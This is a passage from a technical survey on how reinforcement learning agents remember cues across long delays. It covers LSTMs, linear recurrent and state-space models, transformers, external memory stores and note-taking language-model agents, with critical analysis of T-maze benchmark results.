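Even a gradient that crosses the corridor intact may carry little information at first. Let s be +1 for a left sign and −1 for a right one, and suppose that at the junction the memory state contains αs, where α measures how strongly the network has stored the cue. The policy turns left with probability σ(βαs), where β measures how strongly it uses what is stored. Its chance of turning correctly is then the same for both signs:

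P(correct) = σ(αβ)

The slope of this chance with respect to α is β · σ′(αβ), where σ′ is the slope of σ. Storing the cue more strongly has no effect on reward if the policy doesn't use the stored value (β is 0), and using it more strongly has no effect if the network hasn't stored the cue (α is 0). An untrained network starts with small random values of both. The slope is 0.025 at α = β = 0.1 and about 0.2 at α = β = 1, so learning tends to begin slowly and speed up once the network both stores and uses a little of the cue.

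Real tasks are harder than this, because the memory state contains many other things and a single reward at the end has to train the network to store all of them. The reward also doesn't show which observation mattered. *Explain My Surprise* therefore adds a different training signal, which teaches the memory to help predict outcomes that would otherwise be uncertain. Its test mazes have delays of at least 100 steps and no reward before the end.

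### What truncation cuts off

Backpropagation through time must store every activation from the steps it covers, so its memory use grows with episode length. It also can't update the weights until those steps are complete. Most implementations therefore cut episodes into segments and backpropagate only within each one. *Real-Time Recurrent Learning using Trace Units in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces this truncated version to Williams and Peng in 1990.

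Suppose the corridor is 100 steps long and each segment is 40. The network can pass its memory state from one segment to the next, so the cue can still reach the junction. But the algorithm treats the incoming memory state as a constant, so the gradient across a segment boundary is always exactly zero, as Morad, Lu and colleagues (2024) stress in *Recurrent Reinforcement Learning with Memoroids*. The weights that write the cue into memory still change, because the same weights operate at every step, but none of the changes reflects whether storing the cue helped at the junction.

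A recurrent network can thus remember a cue for longer than one training segment, but it generally can't learn to store the cue unless backpropagation reaches it within the segment. *From Eye-blinks to State Construction* (2020) tested this on prediction tasks modelled on animal conditioning, in which a signal precedes an event by some interval. Gated networks learned the connection only when they backpropagated past the onset of the signal. However, longer segments can slow training. Aicher, Foti and Fox (2019), in *Adaptively Truncating Backpropagation Through Time to Control Gradient Bias*, describe a choice between segments so short that training fails to converge and segments so long that it converges slowly.

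An older alternative, real-time recurrent learning, carries the necessary derivatives forward through the episode, so nothing needs truncating. Morad and colleagues put its running time on the order of n⁴ for a network with n units, which is impractical for large networks. Irie, Gopalakrishnan and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Exploring the Promise and Limits of Real-Time Recurrent Learning*, used it in an agent for three-dimensional memory tasks. Trained on fewer than 1.2 billion frames, the agent matched or beat two well-known systems trained on 10 billion. The method is still hard to use in networks with several recurrent layers.

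### Bakker's experiment

In 2001, Bakker tested whether an LSTM could overcome these problems while learning from reward alone. The network had 12 ordinary hidden units and three memory cells, and it estimated the value of each action. Its learning rule sent errors back through the memory cells for any number of time steps, but through the rest of the network for only one. Errors at the junction could therefore reach back to the sign without the computation that full backpropagation requires.

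Bakker varied the corridor's length from 5 to 70 steps and trained ten networks at each length. A run counted as a success if the agent turned correctly more than 80% of the time while still choosing its actions partly at random. In practice, an agent that met this threshold made no wrong turns when it always took the action it rated highest. All ten runs succeeded at every length up to 50 steps, and the number of successful runs fell gradually beyond that.

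Two other systems used the same learning rule and exploration method. A simple recurrent network trained by backpropagation through time could handle only much shorter corridors. The other system was a table of action values with one memory bit that the agent could switch on and off. It did worst, even though one bit is exactly the storage the task requires. Bakker attributes this to the lack of a gradient linking the reward to past events, which leaves the system to find the right use of the bit by chance.

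The LSTM's result also depended on how the agent explored. At first, an agent takes far more steps than it needs to reach the junction, and every episode looks different. Bakker trained a second network to predict where the value estimates were wrong, and made the agent act more randomly there. The agent came to explore at the junction and walk steadily along the corridor, which gave it short, consistent histories to learn from. Bakker calls this mechanism crucial, so the 50-step result reflects both the LSTM and the exploration method. Random digits in the corridor made little difference to either recurrent network, and the LSTM kept its advantage.

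Another test was to balance a pole on a cart whose controls were reversed in half of the episodes. The agent could see which version it was in only during the first 50 steps. Two of ten LSTM agents learned to balance the pole indefinitely in both versions, after 6.25 million steps on average, and the other eight balanced it for hundreds or thousands of steps. The simple recurrent network never learned to balance the pole beyond the first 50 steps.

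### Recurrent agents from 2007 to 2022

Bakker's network learned action values, whereas recurrent policy gradients, which date from 2007, train the policy directly by backpropagating the reward-weighted gradient of the chosen actions through the recurrent connections. The deep Q-network, which learned Atari games from their images, took the last four frames as input. In 2015, Hausknecht and Stone's deep recurrent Q-network replaced this stack with an LSTM that received one frame at a time. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (Bhethanabhotla, Gavves and Biedenkapp, 2026), the recurrent version matched the original's performance and handled incomplete observations better.

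Q-networks of this kind learn from a replay buffer, a large store of past experience from which the algorithm draws random samples. This causes a problem for recurrent agents, because the network needs a memory state to start from when a sample begins in the middle of an episode. If it starts from a blank state, it has no information about the earlier steps. The algorithm can instead save the memory state along with the experience, but the network's weights will have changed by the time the sample is drawn. The saved state is then stale, and the current network may misread it because it would have encoded the same history differently.

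R2D2, a 2019 system, reduced the problem by first running the current network over the preceding segment to produce a more up-to-date starting state. Morad and colleagues note that such remedies improve returns but leave the gradient truncated at the segment boundary.

By 2022 the standard approach was to combine an LSTM or GRU with a general-purpose learning algorithm. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov argued that year that such an approach could be a strong baseline for many partially observable tasks. In *Uncertainty Representations in State-Space Layers for Deep Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2024), Luis, Bottero and colleagues built on the 2022 design because it had performed so well. Specialised methods therefore had to beat a well-tuned LSTM or GRU.

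This work is now old, but LSTMs are still in use. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines an LSTM with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy gradient algorithm. This combination was the best and most stable in preliminary tests. LSTMs also do well on the rewritable T-mazes of *ALER* (2026). The main change since 2022 is in how networks process long episodes during training.

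### Linear recurrence and parallel training

An LSTM has to process an episode one step at a time, because each gate depends on the previous memory state. It can't compute how much of its memory to keep at step 900 until it has computed step 899. Graphics processors are fast because they do thousands of calculations at once, so they do little to speed up this step-by-step processing.

Linear recurrent models remove the dependence. Their update has the form

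h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + b_t

where A_t and b_t may depend on the input at step t but not on h_{t−1}. Two consecutive steps then merge into a single step of the same form:

h_2 = A_2(A_1 h_0 + b_1) + b_2 = (A_2A_1) h_0 + (A_2b_1 + b_2)

The merging is associative, so the grouping of steps does not affect the result. One processor can merge steps 1 and 2 while another merges steps 3 and 4, and a third merge then covers all four steps. A parallel scan extends this to produce the memory state at every step. The number of rounds it needs grows with the logarithm of the episode's length, so doubling the episode adds only one or two. Morad and colleagues point out that the method depends on associativity, which some nonlinear updates also have.

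This speed let them stop splitting episodes into segments. Their method joins whole episodes end to end, with a reset at each boundary so that no information carries over. In their experiments, the truncated gradient was often a poor approximation of the true one, and training on whole episodes raised returns and required less experience.

The family includes several designs:

| Design | A_t | Consequence |
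|---|---|---|
| State-space models such as S5 | Fixed after training | The same rate of forgetting whatever the input |
| Linear Recurrent Unit (LRU) | Fixed, with complex numbers on the diagonal | Each component shrinks and rotates at its own rate |
| Mamba, a selective state-space model | Depends on the input | The input can trigger keeping or forgetting |
| Minimal GRU | 1 − z_t, with z_t computed from the input alone | A GRU whose gate and new content ignore h_{t−1} |

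Speed depends on the structure of A_t. According to *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025), merging two steps takes on the order of N³ operations with full N × N matrices and N with diagonal ones. For 128 components, that is about two million operations compared with 128. Most designs therefore use diagonal matrices, which update each component without using the others.

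A linear layer also loses the ability to change how it updates its content based on what that content is. This rules out the light-switch unit, whose new content is a nonlinear function of its old content, and a gate that stays shut only if the cell already holds a cue. Designers recover some of this ability by stacking layers with nonlinear functions between them. In the noisy T-maze, for example, a nonlinear layer before the recurrence can turn every corridor observation into zero, which serves the same function as the input gate.

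### What a linear memory can track

Linear memories often work under partial observability, even though the belief update multiplies and renormalises probabilities and so isn't linear. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*. Taking logarithms turns multiplication by the observation probabilities into addition. In the Tiger problem, each growl raises or lowers the log-odds that the tiger is on the left by log(0.85/0.15), about 1.73. A linear recurrence with A = 1 can therefore track the agent's belief exactly until the agent opens a door.

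The same works whenever each action moves every environment state to a different, definite next state, because the update then only shuffles the entries of the list of log-probabilities before adding the new evidence. It fails when transitions are random, because several states can then lead to the same one, and the logarithm of a sum is not the sum of the logarithms. For transitions that are definite except for a small probability ε of something else, Zhao and colleagues construct a linear filter:

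w_t = (1 − δ) P w_{t−1} + δ · (log-probability of the observation in each state)

P does the shuffling, and 1 − δ acts as a forget gate. The filter's long-run probability of misidentifying the environment state is, to leading order, at most proportional to ε log(1/ε), and no method's error can shrink at a faster rate as ε falls. The best δ also falls with ε, so the retention factor 1 − δ should be closer to 1 in more predictable environments. If the state is instead redrawn at random at every step, memory doesn't help.

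They then trained PPO agents in a small game, RingWorld, in which an agent moves around a ring of 12 positions and sees only which of four beacons seems strongest. Agents with the exact belief state earned the most reward, and agents with the fixed linear filter learned quickly and came close. Agents with an S5 memory trained from scratch did worse, even though that memory had 256 components and the filter had only 12. The hand-built filter is also a linear memory, so at least part of the shortfall must come from learning rather than linearity. Luis and colleagues also report that earlier results for state-space models in reinforcement learning conflict, which suggests that implementation details matter a good deal.

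If retention should be near 1, a designer might fix it at exactly 1. Bhethanabhotla and colleagues do this with complex-valued networks whose recurrent step rotates the memory state without shrinking it. They add a nonlinear function after each rotation, so these networks cannot use the parallel scan. In a T-maze with a corridor of 75 steps, the networks finished level with a GRU. In RockSample, where a rover must judge rocks from repeated noisy readings, the best of them earned about twice as much reward as the GRU on the smaller of two maps. But the new networks collected 256 steps for each update, more than the GRU did, so some of the gain may come from the longer segments.

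### Storing an estimate together with its uncertainty

The Tiger agent has to know how sure it is, and not only which side is more likely. An ordinary recurrent network can learn to encode this, but nothing in its design requires it to. Luis and colleagues build it in with a layer based on the Kalman filter, a classical method for tracking a quantity through noisy measurements. Each component carries an estimate x and a variance v, which measures the uncertainty. When a measurement y with noise variance n arrives, the layer computes

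K = v / (v + n), new x = x + K(y − x), new v = (1 − K)v

K works as a gate that opens more or less depending on uncertainty. If v and n both start at 1 and the quantity never changes, K falls from ½ to ⅓ to ¼, so each new measurement moves the estimate less than the last. These updates are also associative, so the layer can compute them with a parallel scan.

The main test resembles the Tiger problem. The agent draws noisy numbers and has to say whether their true average is above or below zero. Each draw reduces its reward by an amount that varied between experiments, and the amount of noise differs between episodes. The Kalman layer earned more reward than a GRU, a transformer, Mamba and a plain state-space model, and it matched an agent that received the exact Bayesian estimate and its uncertainty. It did so by drawing more numbers when the noise was high. When the draws were noisier than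 any in training, it was still the best of the learned memories but did worse than the agent with the exact estimate. The policy never reads the variance directly, so the variance helps only by setting the gate.

*Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Xiao, 2026) gives the policy both numbers. RWKV is a recurrent architecture developed for language models, and the experiment uses a small imitation of it. The agent sees noisy readings of a hidden label. It loses 0.05 reward when it waits, gains 1 for a correct guess, and loses 1 for a wrong one.

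| Policy | Average return | Return with noise above the training range |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 0.909 | 0.630 |
| Recurrent summary | 0.924 | 0.643 |
| Estimate with uncertainty | 0.919 | 0.650 |

The differences between the two recurrent versions are smaller than the reported spread across three training runs. The memoryless policy comes within 0.02 of the best, so any memory can help only a little on this task. Two additions, a gate controlled by the uncertainty and direct training on the correct belief, did not improve returns under the higher noise. Luis and colleagues' results are therefore the stronger evidence for storing uncertainty explicitly.

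### Recall without trained recurrence

Wang and colleagues asked how much of the recurrent part needs training. They gave GRUs and LRUs random recurrent weights, froze them, and used reward to train only the surrounding layers. In one test, the network receives a single bit, then zeros, and must then output the bit.

| Memory | Longest delay with 100% success |
|---|---|
| Trained GRU | 128 steps |
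| Frozen GRU | 128 steps |
| Trained LRU | 512 steps |
| Frozen LRU | 256 steps |

Across 18 settings of POPGym, a set of memory tasks, the frozen LRU scored slightly higher than the trained one (0.464 against 0.458), and the frozen GRU reached 89% of the trained GRU's score. A random recurrent network already retains traces of much of its past input, and the trained layers can learn to pick out the useful part. Finding a cue in a memory state therefore does not show that reward taught the recurrent weights to keep it.

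Freezing has limits. When Wang and colleagues also froze the layers that combine the recurrent units' outputs, the LRU's score fell to 0.392. They cite earlier experiments in which agents with frozen networks failed at tasks that required counting or accumulating evidence.

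## Attention, external stores and the overwriting of old cues

A recurrent network stores everything it carries forward in a fixed-size memory state, so new information can displace old. An attention mechanism keeps a separate entry for each past step and selects which entries to read when the information is needed.

### Reading a cue by attention

Attention is the central operation of the transformer, the network behind most large language models. At each step, the network multiplies its input by three trained matrices to get a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It adds the key and value to a store, which it searches using the query. *Decision Titan* (Waide and Lieck, 2026) describes attention as a recurrent network whose memory state is a list of key–value pairs that grows by one at every step.

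To read from the list, the network scores each entry i by how well its key k_i matches the current query q, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and adds up the values v_i in those proportions:

score_i = q · k_i / √d

weight_i = exp(score_i) / Σ_j exp(score_j)

read-out = Σ_i weight_i v_i

Here d is the number of components in each key, and dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with d.

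In the T-maze, suppose that the sign's value is +1 for left and −1 for right, and that corridor entries have a value of 0. At the junction, the read-out is then the sign's value multiplied by its weight. If the sign's key has a score of s and every other key has a score of 0, that weight is e^s / (e^s + N), where N is the number of other entries:

| Score of the sign | Weight among 100 other entries | Weight among 1,500 other entries |
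|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.07% |
| 5 | 60% | 9% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 94% |

The age of the sign doesn't appear in the formula. A longer corridor makes the sign harder to read only because it adds entries, and a slightly higher score makes up for them. (Attention on its own also ignores the order of the entries, so designers add information about position to each input.)

Attention helps the gradient in the same way, because each entry's weight is also the fraction of the learning signal that reaches its value. In an untrained network with roughly equal scores, a sign among 50 other entries gets about 0.02 of the signal, compared with 0.0000002 for an LSTM with a forget-gate bias of 1.

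### When the cue leaves the window

A transformer compares every new query with every stored key, so the work for a whole episode grows with the square of its length. Most transformers therefore keep only the last k steps, called the context window, and delete older entries, after which no query can recover the cues they held.

Waide and Lieck demonstrate this with a small T-maze. The agent sees a cue and then waits five steps, so the cue is six steps old when the agent needs it. A correct answer scores 0 and a wrong one −1. A transformer with a five-step window averaged about −0.5, so it was guessing, even though its window was only one step too short.

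Transformers were also hard to train with reinforcement learning at first. *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that standard ones were too unstable and often failed to learn. To fix this, the paper introduces the gated Transformer-XL (GTrXL), which changes how each layer combines its input with its output. A standard layer adds the two and normalises the sum. The survey *Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that GTrXL normalises only the copy of the input that enters the layer's computation, so another copy can pass through all the layers unchanged. GTrXL also replaces the addition with a gate like the one in a GRU, which controls how much of the input and output to pass on.

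GTrXL's changes to the transformer let the agent first learn to react to its current observation and use its memory later. GTrXL outperformed LSTMs on a suite of 30 three-dimensional tasks and on two other memory tasks. It also caches activations from earlier steps, so it can use information from before the current segment. But its gates operate between layers rather than between time steps, so they don't remove old cues from the cache as an LSTM's forget gate can from its cell state.

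### Remembering for 1,500 steps

The longest delay Ni and colleagues tested was 1,500 steps, in the Passive T-Maze. They compared an LSTM with a small GPT-2-style transformer. Both received the entire history of the episode and worked best with one layer. The transformer solved the task at every length from 50 to 1,500 steps. The LSTM began to fail at 250 steps, where its average return fell below the 0.5 that an agent can earn without memory, so forgetting the sign can't explain all of the shortfall.

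The result also depended on how the agents explored. They learned by double deep Q-learning, a variant of the deep Q-network, and took random actions at a rate that fell to 1/T, where T is the episode length. Ni and colleagues call the falling rate critical. A single wrong move reduces the agent's reward, and at a rate of 1/T about 37% of episodes contain no random action. At a fixed rate of 1%, only about three in ten million episodes of 1,500 steps would contain none.

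The advantage was much smaller when the agents learned from images. In Passive Visual Match, the agent sees a colour, collects apples for a while, and must then choose the square of that colour from three. For delays above 120 steps, the transformer chose correctly slightly more often than the LSTM, but both were close to the one-third expected from guessing. The transformer collected far more apples, however. Longer episodes contain more apples, so the final choice contributes a smaller share of the total reward and is harder to learn.

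Transformers did not solve long-term credit assignment. Both types of agent failed the Active T-Maze at 250 steps, even though they could reach the junction. Attention lets an agent at the junction access its earlier observation of the sign directly, but only in episodes where it first stepped left to read the sign.

At around 100 steps, transformers did better than LSTMs in the Active T-Maze and in the similar Key-to-Door task. A second layer helped at these lengths, but four layers were no better than two, and extra layers didn't help at longer lengths. On most of the simulated robot tasks that needed only a short memory, transformers required more experience than LSTMs to perform as well.

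### Carrying summaries past the window

One way to keep a long history manageable is to compress it. *Memo* (Gupta, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) divides the episode into segments of about 256 steps. At the end of each segment, the transformer produces 32 summary entries. From then on it can attend to all the summaries so far and to the current segment, but not to the original observations from earlier segments. At step 1,000, for example, it attends to 96 summary entries and 232 recent observations instead of 1,000 observations. The transformer learns what to include in the summaries from the reward, through gradients that pass from later decisions back into every earlier summary.

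Memo's store still grows, at about one-eighth of the usual rate. The recurrent memory transformer uses less memory because it keeps only the latest set of summaries, but it has to copy a cue from one set to the next until the cue is needed. Gupta and colleagues compared the two in a T-maze with a long corridor (they give its length as 10,000 steps in the text but 2,000 in the label on the learning curves). The recurrent version took ten times as long as Memo to first reach an average reward of 1.0, and it never held that score for three checkpoints in a row. A transformer with access to the full history learned about as fast as Memo.

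In the main experiment, agents searched simulated houses for a series of objects. Memo used an eighth as many entries as the full-history transformer, and its success rate was 7.5% higher. Two variants tested the importance of the gradient. One sent it back through only the two previous segments and improved less during a trial. The other used the same pretrained starting point but sent the gradient through all segments, and it initially did slightly better than Memo. Summaries of 32 entries worked better than summaries of 16 or 64.

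Gupta and colleagues then limited the store to its most recent entries. Memo kept its performance with 1,024 entries, but the full-history transformer's performance dropped sharply once it could keep only 6,000 steps. However, an agent searching a house can come across an object again after losing the relevant summary, while a T-maze agent that had lost its summary would have to guess.

### A small network as the store

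Waide and Lieck's agent, Decision Titan, stores cues in the parameters of a small neural network inside the larger one. Whenever new inputs arrive, the agent trains this inner network to output a value when given its key. To recall something, the agent gives the inner network a query. If the query resembles an old key, the output should resemble the old value. Because these parameters change while the agent acts and reset at the start of each episode, they are part of the memory state, unlike the agent's ordinary weights.

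The update is

s_t = γ_t s_{t−1} − η_t · (gradient of M's error on the new pair)

θ_t = (1 − α_t) θ_{t−1} + s_t

where θ stands for M's parameters. The agent computes three gates from its input: η sets how strongly to write, α how much to forget, and γ how long earlier writes continue to have an effect. Researchers call this continuing effect momentum.

Decision Titan solved the T-maze with the same five-step window that left the ordinary transformer guessing. In X-Maze, a harder test, the agent sees up to ten instructions, each of one of ten kinds, and must repeat them in order after a wait. Successful agents repeated every instruction correctly after waits of up to 100 steps, 20 times the window. Some trained on waits of 96 to 100 steps still did so after 175 steps. Others failed when the wait was much shorter than in training, apparently because momentum needed time to strengthen the stored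 value.

The agent's recall was perfect when each instruction came with an identifying number that appeared again when the instruction was due. When a single signal indicated only that it was time to start, the average score was around −5.7, compared with −9 for random answers. Without a number to match, the query had little in common with the key of the relevant instruction.

Momentum seems to be essential to how the agent learns. In one successful run the forgetting gate was about 0.3, which would leave 0.056% of a stored value after the 21 updates between cue and recall, but γ stayed near 0.95 and kept the original write active. With momentum, 100% of the agents learned to bridge waits of 50 steps and 40% learned to bridge waits of 100 in the usual training time, while none learned either without it. No gradient passes from one chunk of the episode to the next, so Waide and Lieck think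 the agent has to find a trace of the cue in M by chance before it can learn to use it. In support of this, adding parallel copies of M made learning faster, although only one copy carried the information in the end.

These agents learned by imitating 10,000 perfect demonstrations, not by trial and error. The experiments therefore show that the mechanism can hold a cue, but they don't show that reward alone could teach an agent to use it. Waide and Lieck suspect that recall eventually fails because every update changes parameters that also hold older information. They contrast this with ELMUR, an agent that overwrites only its least recently used entry and has handled T-maze corridors of a million steps.

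### Stores with explicit reads and writes

ELMUR's store consists of separate slots, so the agent can rewrite one and leave the others alone. *ALER*, a 2026 agent that combines an LSTM with ten such slots, shows the operations clearly. To read, it compares a query with the content of each slot, much as in attention. To write a new vector x, it gives each slot i a weight w_i and updates the slot's content m_i:

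m_i ← (1 − w_i) m_i + w_i x

The weights that a write gives to the memory slots add up to 1. If one slot's weight is close to 1, a single write replaces almost all of that slot's content, and the other slots barely change. A slot keeps its content as long as later writes give it little weight.

An earlier design shows why it matters which slot is overwritten. *Learning What to Remember* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2018) gave an agent four slots, each holding one image, in a corridor where a sign in the first cell indicated the correct exit. If the agent always discards the oldest image, it keeps only the last four, so it soon loses the sign and picks the same exit every time. Jung and colleagues instead used reward to train a small recurrent network to decide which image to discard. The network learned to keep the sign and discard views of the corridor. After training only in corridors of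 length 5, 7 and 9, the agent could find the correct exit in corridors of length up to 200.

The gain was smaller in randomly generated mazes. For an agent without other recurrent connections, the learned rule raised the best success rate from 68.9% to 73.2% in mazes of ordinary size and from 60.4% to 74.8% in large ones. When the agent also had a recurrent network, which can carry some information outside the slots, the rule improved success by about four percentage points in ordinary mazes and three in large ones.

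Two more recent designs replace the slots with a matrix of numbers that the agent updates as a whole:

M_t = C_t ⊙ M_{t−1} + U_t

The symbol ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two matrices. U_t is the new content, and C_t determines how much of each old entry remains. In Fast and Forgetful Memory (FFM), training fixes a set of decay rates, so old content fades at the same rates whatever the agent sees. In Stable Hadamard Memory (SHM), C_t depends on the current input, so the network can strengthen or suppress particular entries. Both are linear recurrences that a parallel scan can process.

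### Agents that write notes

Agents built on language models can keep their memory as text. When such an agent's context window fills up, the surrounding software replaces its contents. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) gives the agent files that survive the replacement. The tasks, which include shopping, coding and research, require information from before the replacement, so the agent has to write down what it will need, much as the T-maze agent has to store the sign. PPO trains the model using only the reward for completing the task. A trained model achieved a higher average success rate than agents with separately designed memory systems. The paper attributes this partly to pretraining, which already gives language models a tendency to use files.

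A sequel, *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (2026), measures how such an agent uses its notes, although it trains the agent by distillation (matching a teacher model's outputs) instead of by reward. The agent wrote 337 notes over 65 episodes of command-line tasks, or 5.2 per episode, compared with 1.7 before training. It read back 329 of them after its context had been replaced exactly once, and never reread three. It also kept most of its success when the software cleared the context without waiting for it to save a note.

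In *MEMENTO* (2026), a model learned to take notes by imitation and then improved through reward. Its accuracy on questions about whole books rose from 36.9% to 67.8%, with at most 20,000 tokens in view at a time.

Credit assignment is still a problem when an agent keeps written notes. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) describes an earlier system, MemAgent, that reads a long document in pieces and rewrites a short text memory after each one. A single reward for the final answer applies to every rewrite. If the answer is wrong because the third rewrite dropped a name, the reward doesn't show which rewrite caused the error.

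### Replacing one cue with the next

Most of these experiments test retention, since the cue stays valid until the agent uses it. To test rewriting, Shchendrigin and colleagues built the Endless T-Maze, which joins several T-mazes end to end. Each corridor begins with a new sign, visible for one step, and only the latest sign matters at the next junction. The reward is 1 for a correct turn and -1 for a wrong one. An episode succeeds only if the agent gets through every corridor, so guessing succeeds half the time with one corridor, 13% of the time with three, 3% with five and 0.1% with ten.

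They trained five agents with PPO: an LSTM, FFM, SHM, GTrXL and a network without memory. Corridors either all had the same length or had random lengths up to a maximum. These are the average success rates, with each agent tested under the conditions it trained on:

| Corridor length | Corridors | LSTM | FFM | SHM | GTrXL | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
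| Always 5 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Always 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Always 5 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Always 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Always 10 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Always 10 | 5 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Always 10 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Random, up to 5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
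| Random, up to 5 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Random, up to 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Random, up to 5 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random, up to 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Random, up to 10 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Random, up to 10 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Random, up to 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

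With ten corridors of random length, the LSTM always succeeded and the other agents almost never did. FFM matched or beat the LSTM in seven of the eight fixed-length settings. The table is more reliable than the accompanying text, which reports perfect scores for the LSTM, FFM and SHM in all four single-corridor settings. In the table, SHM scored 1.00 in only one of those settings, and FFM scored 0.92 in another.

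Shchendrigin and colleagues state that each figure averages ten training runs, but some of the standard errors they report are too large for that. The standard error of ten success rates can't exceed 0.17, yet several entries have larger errors, including 0.31 for the LSTM's success rate of 0.69. An error of 0.31 is possible only with three runs or fewer. Small differences in the table therefore mean little.

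A calculation suggests why random lengths might be hard for a memory like FFM. Suppose an agent's memory adds +1 for each left sign and −1 for each right sign and keeps a fraction f of its content at each step, and the agent turns left if the total is positive and right if it is negative. If signs arrive every ten steps and f is 0.9, each old sign has shrunk to 35% or less by the time a new one appears, and all the old signs together can't outweigh it. If they arrive two steps apart, the previous two have strengths of 0.81 and 0.66 and together can outweigh the new one. Lowering f to 0.7 would prevent this, but only 3% of a sign would then be left after ten steps. FFM has many decay rates and can combine them, so this doesn't prove that it must fail. An LSTM can avoid the trade-off by clearing its cell when a new sign appears and keeping it unchanged otherwise.

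To test whether gates explain the LSTM's lead, Shchendrigin and colleagues also trained a GRU and a simple recurrent network without gates, using fixed corridor lengths. They then tested the agents on numbers and lengths of corridors not used in training. The simple network succeeded in only a limited set of cases. The GRU generalized to different numbers of corridors and to some extent to different lengths, while the LSTM generalized best to different lengths. These results support the view that gates help with rewriting, but they don't isolate the forget gate, because the three networks also differ in other ways. The comparison also leaves out random corridor lengths, where the LSTM's lead was largest.

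### Unequal training

The scores of the agent without memory suggest another explanation for some of the gaps. This agent can see its position in the corridor, so it could walk to each junction and guess. With one corridor of random length, guessing would succeed half the time, but the agent succeeded only about a quarter of the time. FFM scored 0.00 with three corridors of random length up to 10, where guessing would give 0.13. These agents must have been failing at something more basic than remembering the sign, such as reaching the junction and turning there.

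The published settings may explain the LSTM's lead. All the agents trained for two million steps, but the LSTM collected 2,048 steps at a time and made about 39,000 small updates to its weights. FFM, SHM and the agent without memory collected 65,536 steps at a time and made about 1,500 updates. GTrXL made about 2,900. The LSTM also received a bonus for varied actions that was 100 times as large as FFM's and SHM's, which would have encouraged it to explore more. Shchendrigin and colleagues tuned each agent separately, but the experiment can't show how much of the LSTM's lead comes from its memory.

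Their other task, Color-Cubes, hides the colours of the cubes that the agent must find, and it gives a different ranking. The easiest version has one cube, and the agent doesn't need to rewrite its memory. FFM, SHM and GTrXL scored 1.00, the LSTM 0.52 and the agent without memory 0.00. The medium version has three cubes on a 5 × 5 grid and three targets in succession. Cubes that aren't the current target sometimes jump to new cells, and the agent then sees all the positions and colours again. In the extreme version it sees only the new positions, and must compare them with what it remembers to work out which cube moved.

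Every agent scored 0.00 on both harder versions, so the results don't show which kind of memory is better at selective updating, or even that memory was the obstacle. The agents might have failed for the same reasons that kept some of them from guessing properly in the Endless T-Maze.

*ALER*, by the same four researchers, reports at least 0.82 in all 16 of its Endless T-Maze settings, so a design with an external store can handle repeated rewriting. It also adds tasks in which a later observation changes the meaning of the original cue, such as a marker in the corridor that means "turn the opposite way". The agent can't replace the old cue with the marker, because the correct turn depends on both. If another marker can cancel all earlier changes, the agent has to keep the original cue as well as the current answer. *ALER* succeeded at least 99% of the time on all five combinations of markers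 in its T-maze.

### Why one transformer succeeded and another guessed

Ni and colleagues' transformer remembered a sign for 1,500 steps, while the one in the Endless T-Maze chose at about chance level after a single corridor of five. Memory capacity can't explain the difference. GTrXL had a cache of 100 steps and was the larger network, and the sign it needed was never more than about ten steps old. The two experiments differed in several other ways:

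| | Passive T-Maze | Endless T-Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | GPT-2 design, one layer | GTrXL, four layers |
| Learning algorithm | Double deep Q-learning, which reuses old experience | PPO, which learns from recent experience |
| Training | Up to 10 million steps | 2 million steps |
| Reward in the corridor | A penalty for falling behind schedule | A penalty of 0.01 per step |
| Exploration | Random actions, falling to about one per episode | A very small bonus for varied actions |

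The reward in the Passive T-Maze gives the agent immediate feedback on whether it is walking correctly, so the agent soon reaches the junction reliably and only has to learn what to do there. In the Endless T-Maze, the penalty applies only when the agent fails to move forward, according to the main text, but also applies to forward steps, according to the appendix. If the appendix is right, the penalty gives the agent no immediate reason to prefer walking to standing still.

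Shchendrigin and colleagues suggest that GTrXL becomes unstable when rewards are sparse, citing its perfect score on the easiest Color-Cubes task, where rewards and penalties are frequent. This is plausible, but too little training would produce the same pattern, and Ni and colleagues found that transformers often need more experience than LSTMs even on tasks that require only a short memory. GTrXL also scored 0.61 with ten corridors of length 5, where guessing would succeed about once in a thousand episodes, which is hard to reconcile with a basic inability to rewrite its memory. Neither study changed one factor at a time. Training Ni and colleagues' transformer on the Endless T-Maze with their algorithm would show whether the task itself is the obstacle.

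## What memory benchmarks measure

A memory benchmark is useful only if a higher score is evidence of better memory. But an agent can score higher because its network is larger or easier to train, or because it has improved at a part of the task that needs little memory. The Endless T-Maze results have this problem, since some of the agents that failed had apparently not learned to reach a junction and turn. Newer benchmarks address this problem by varying how much information agents can see in the same task.

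### Three versions of Battleship

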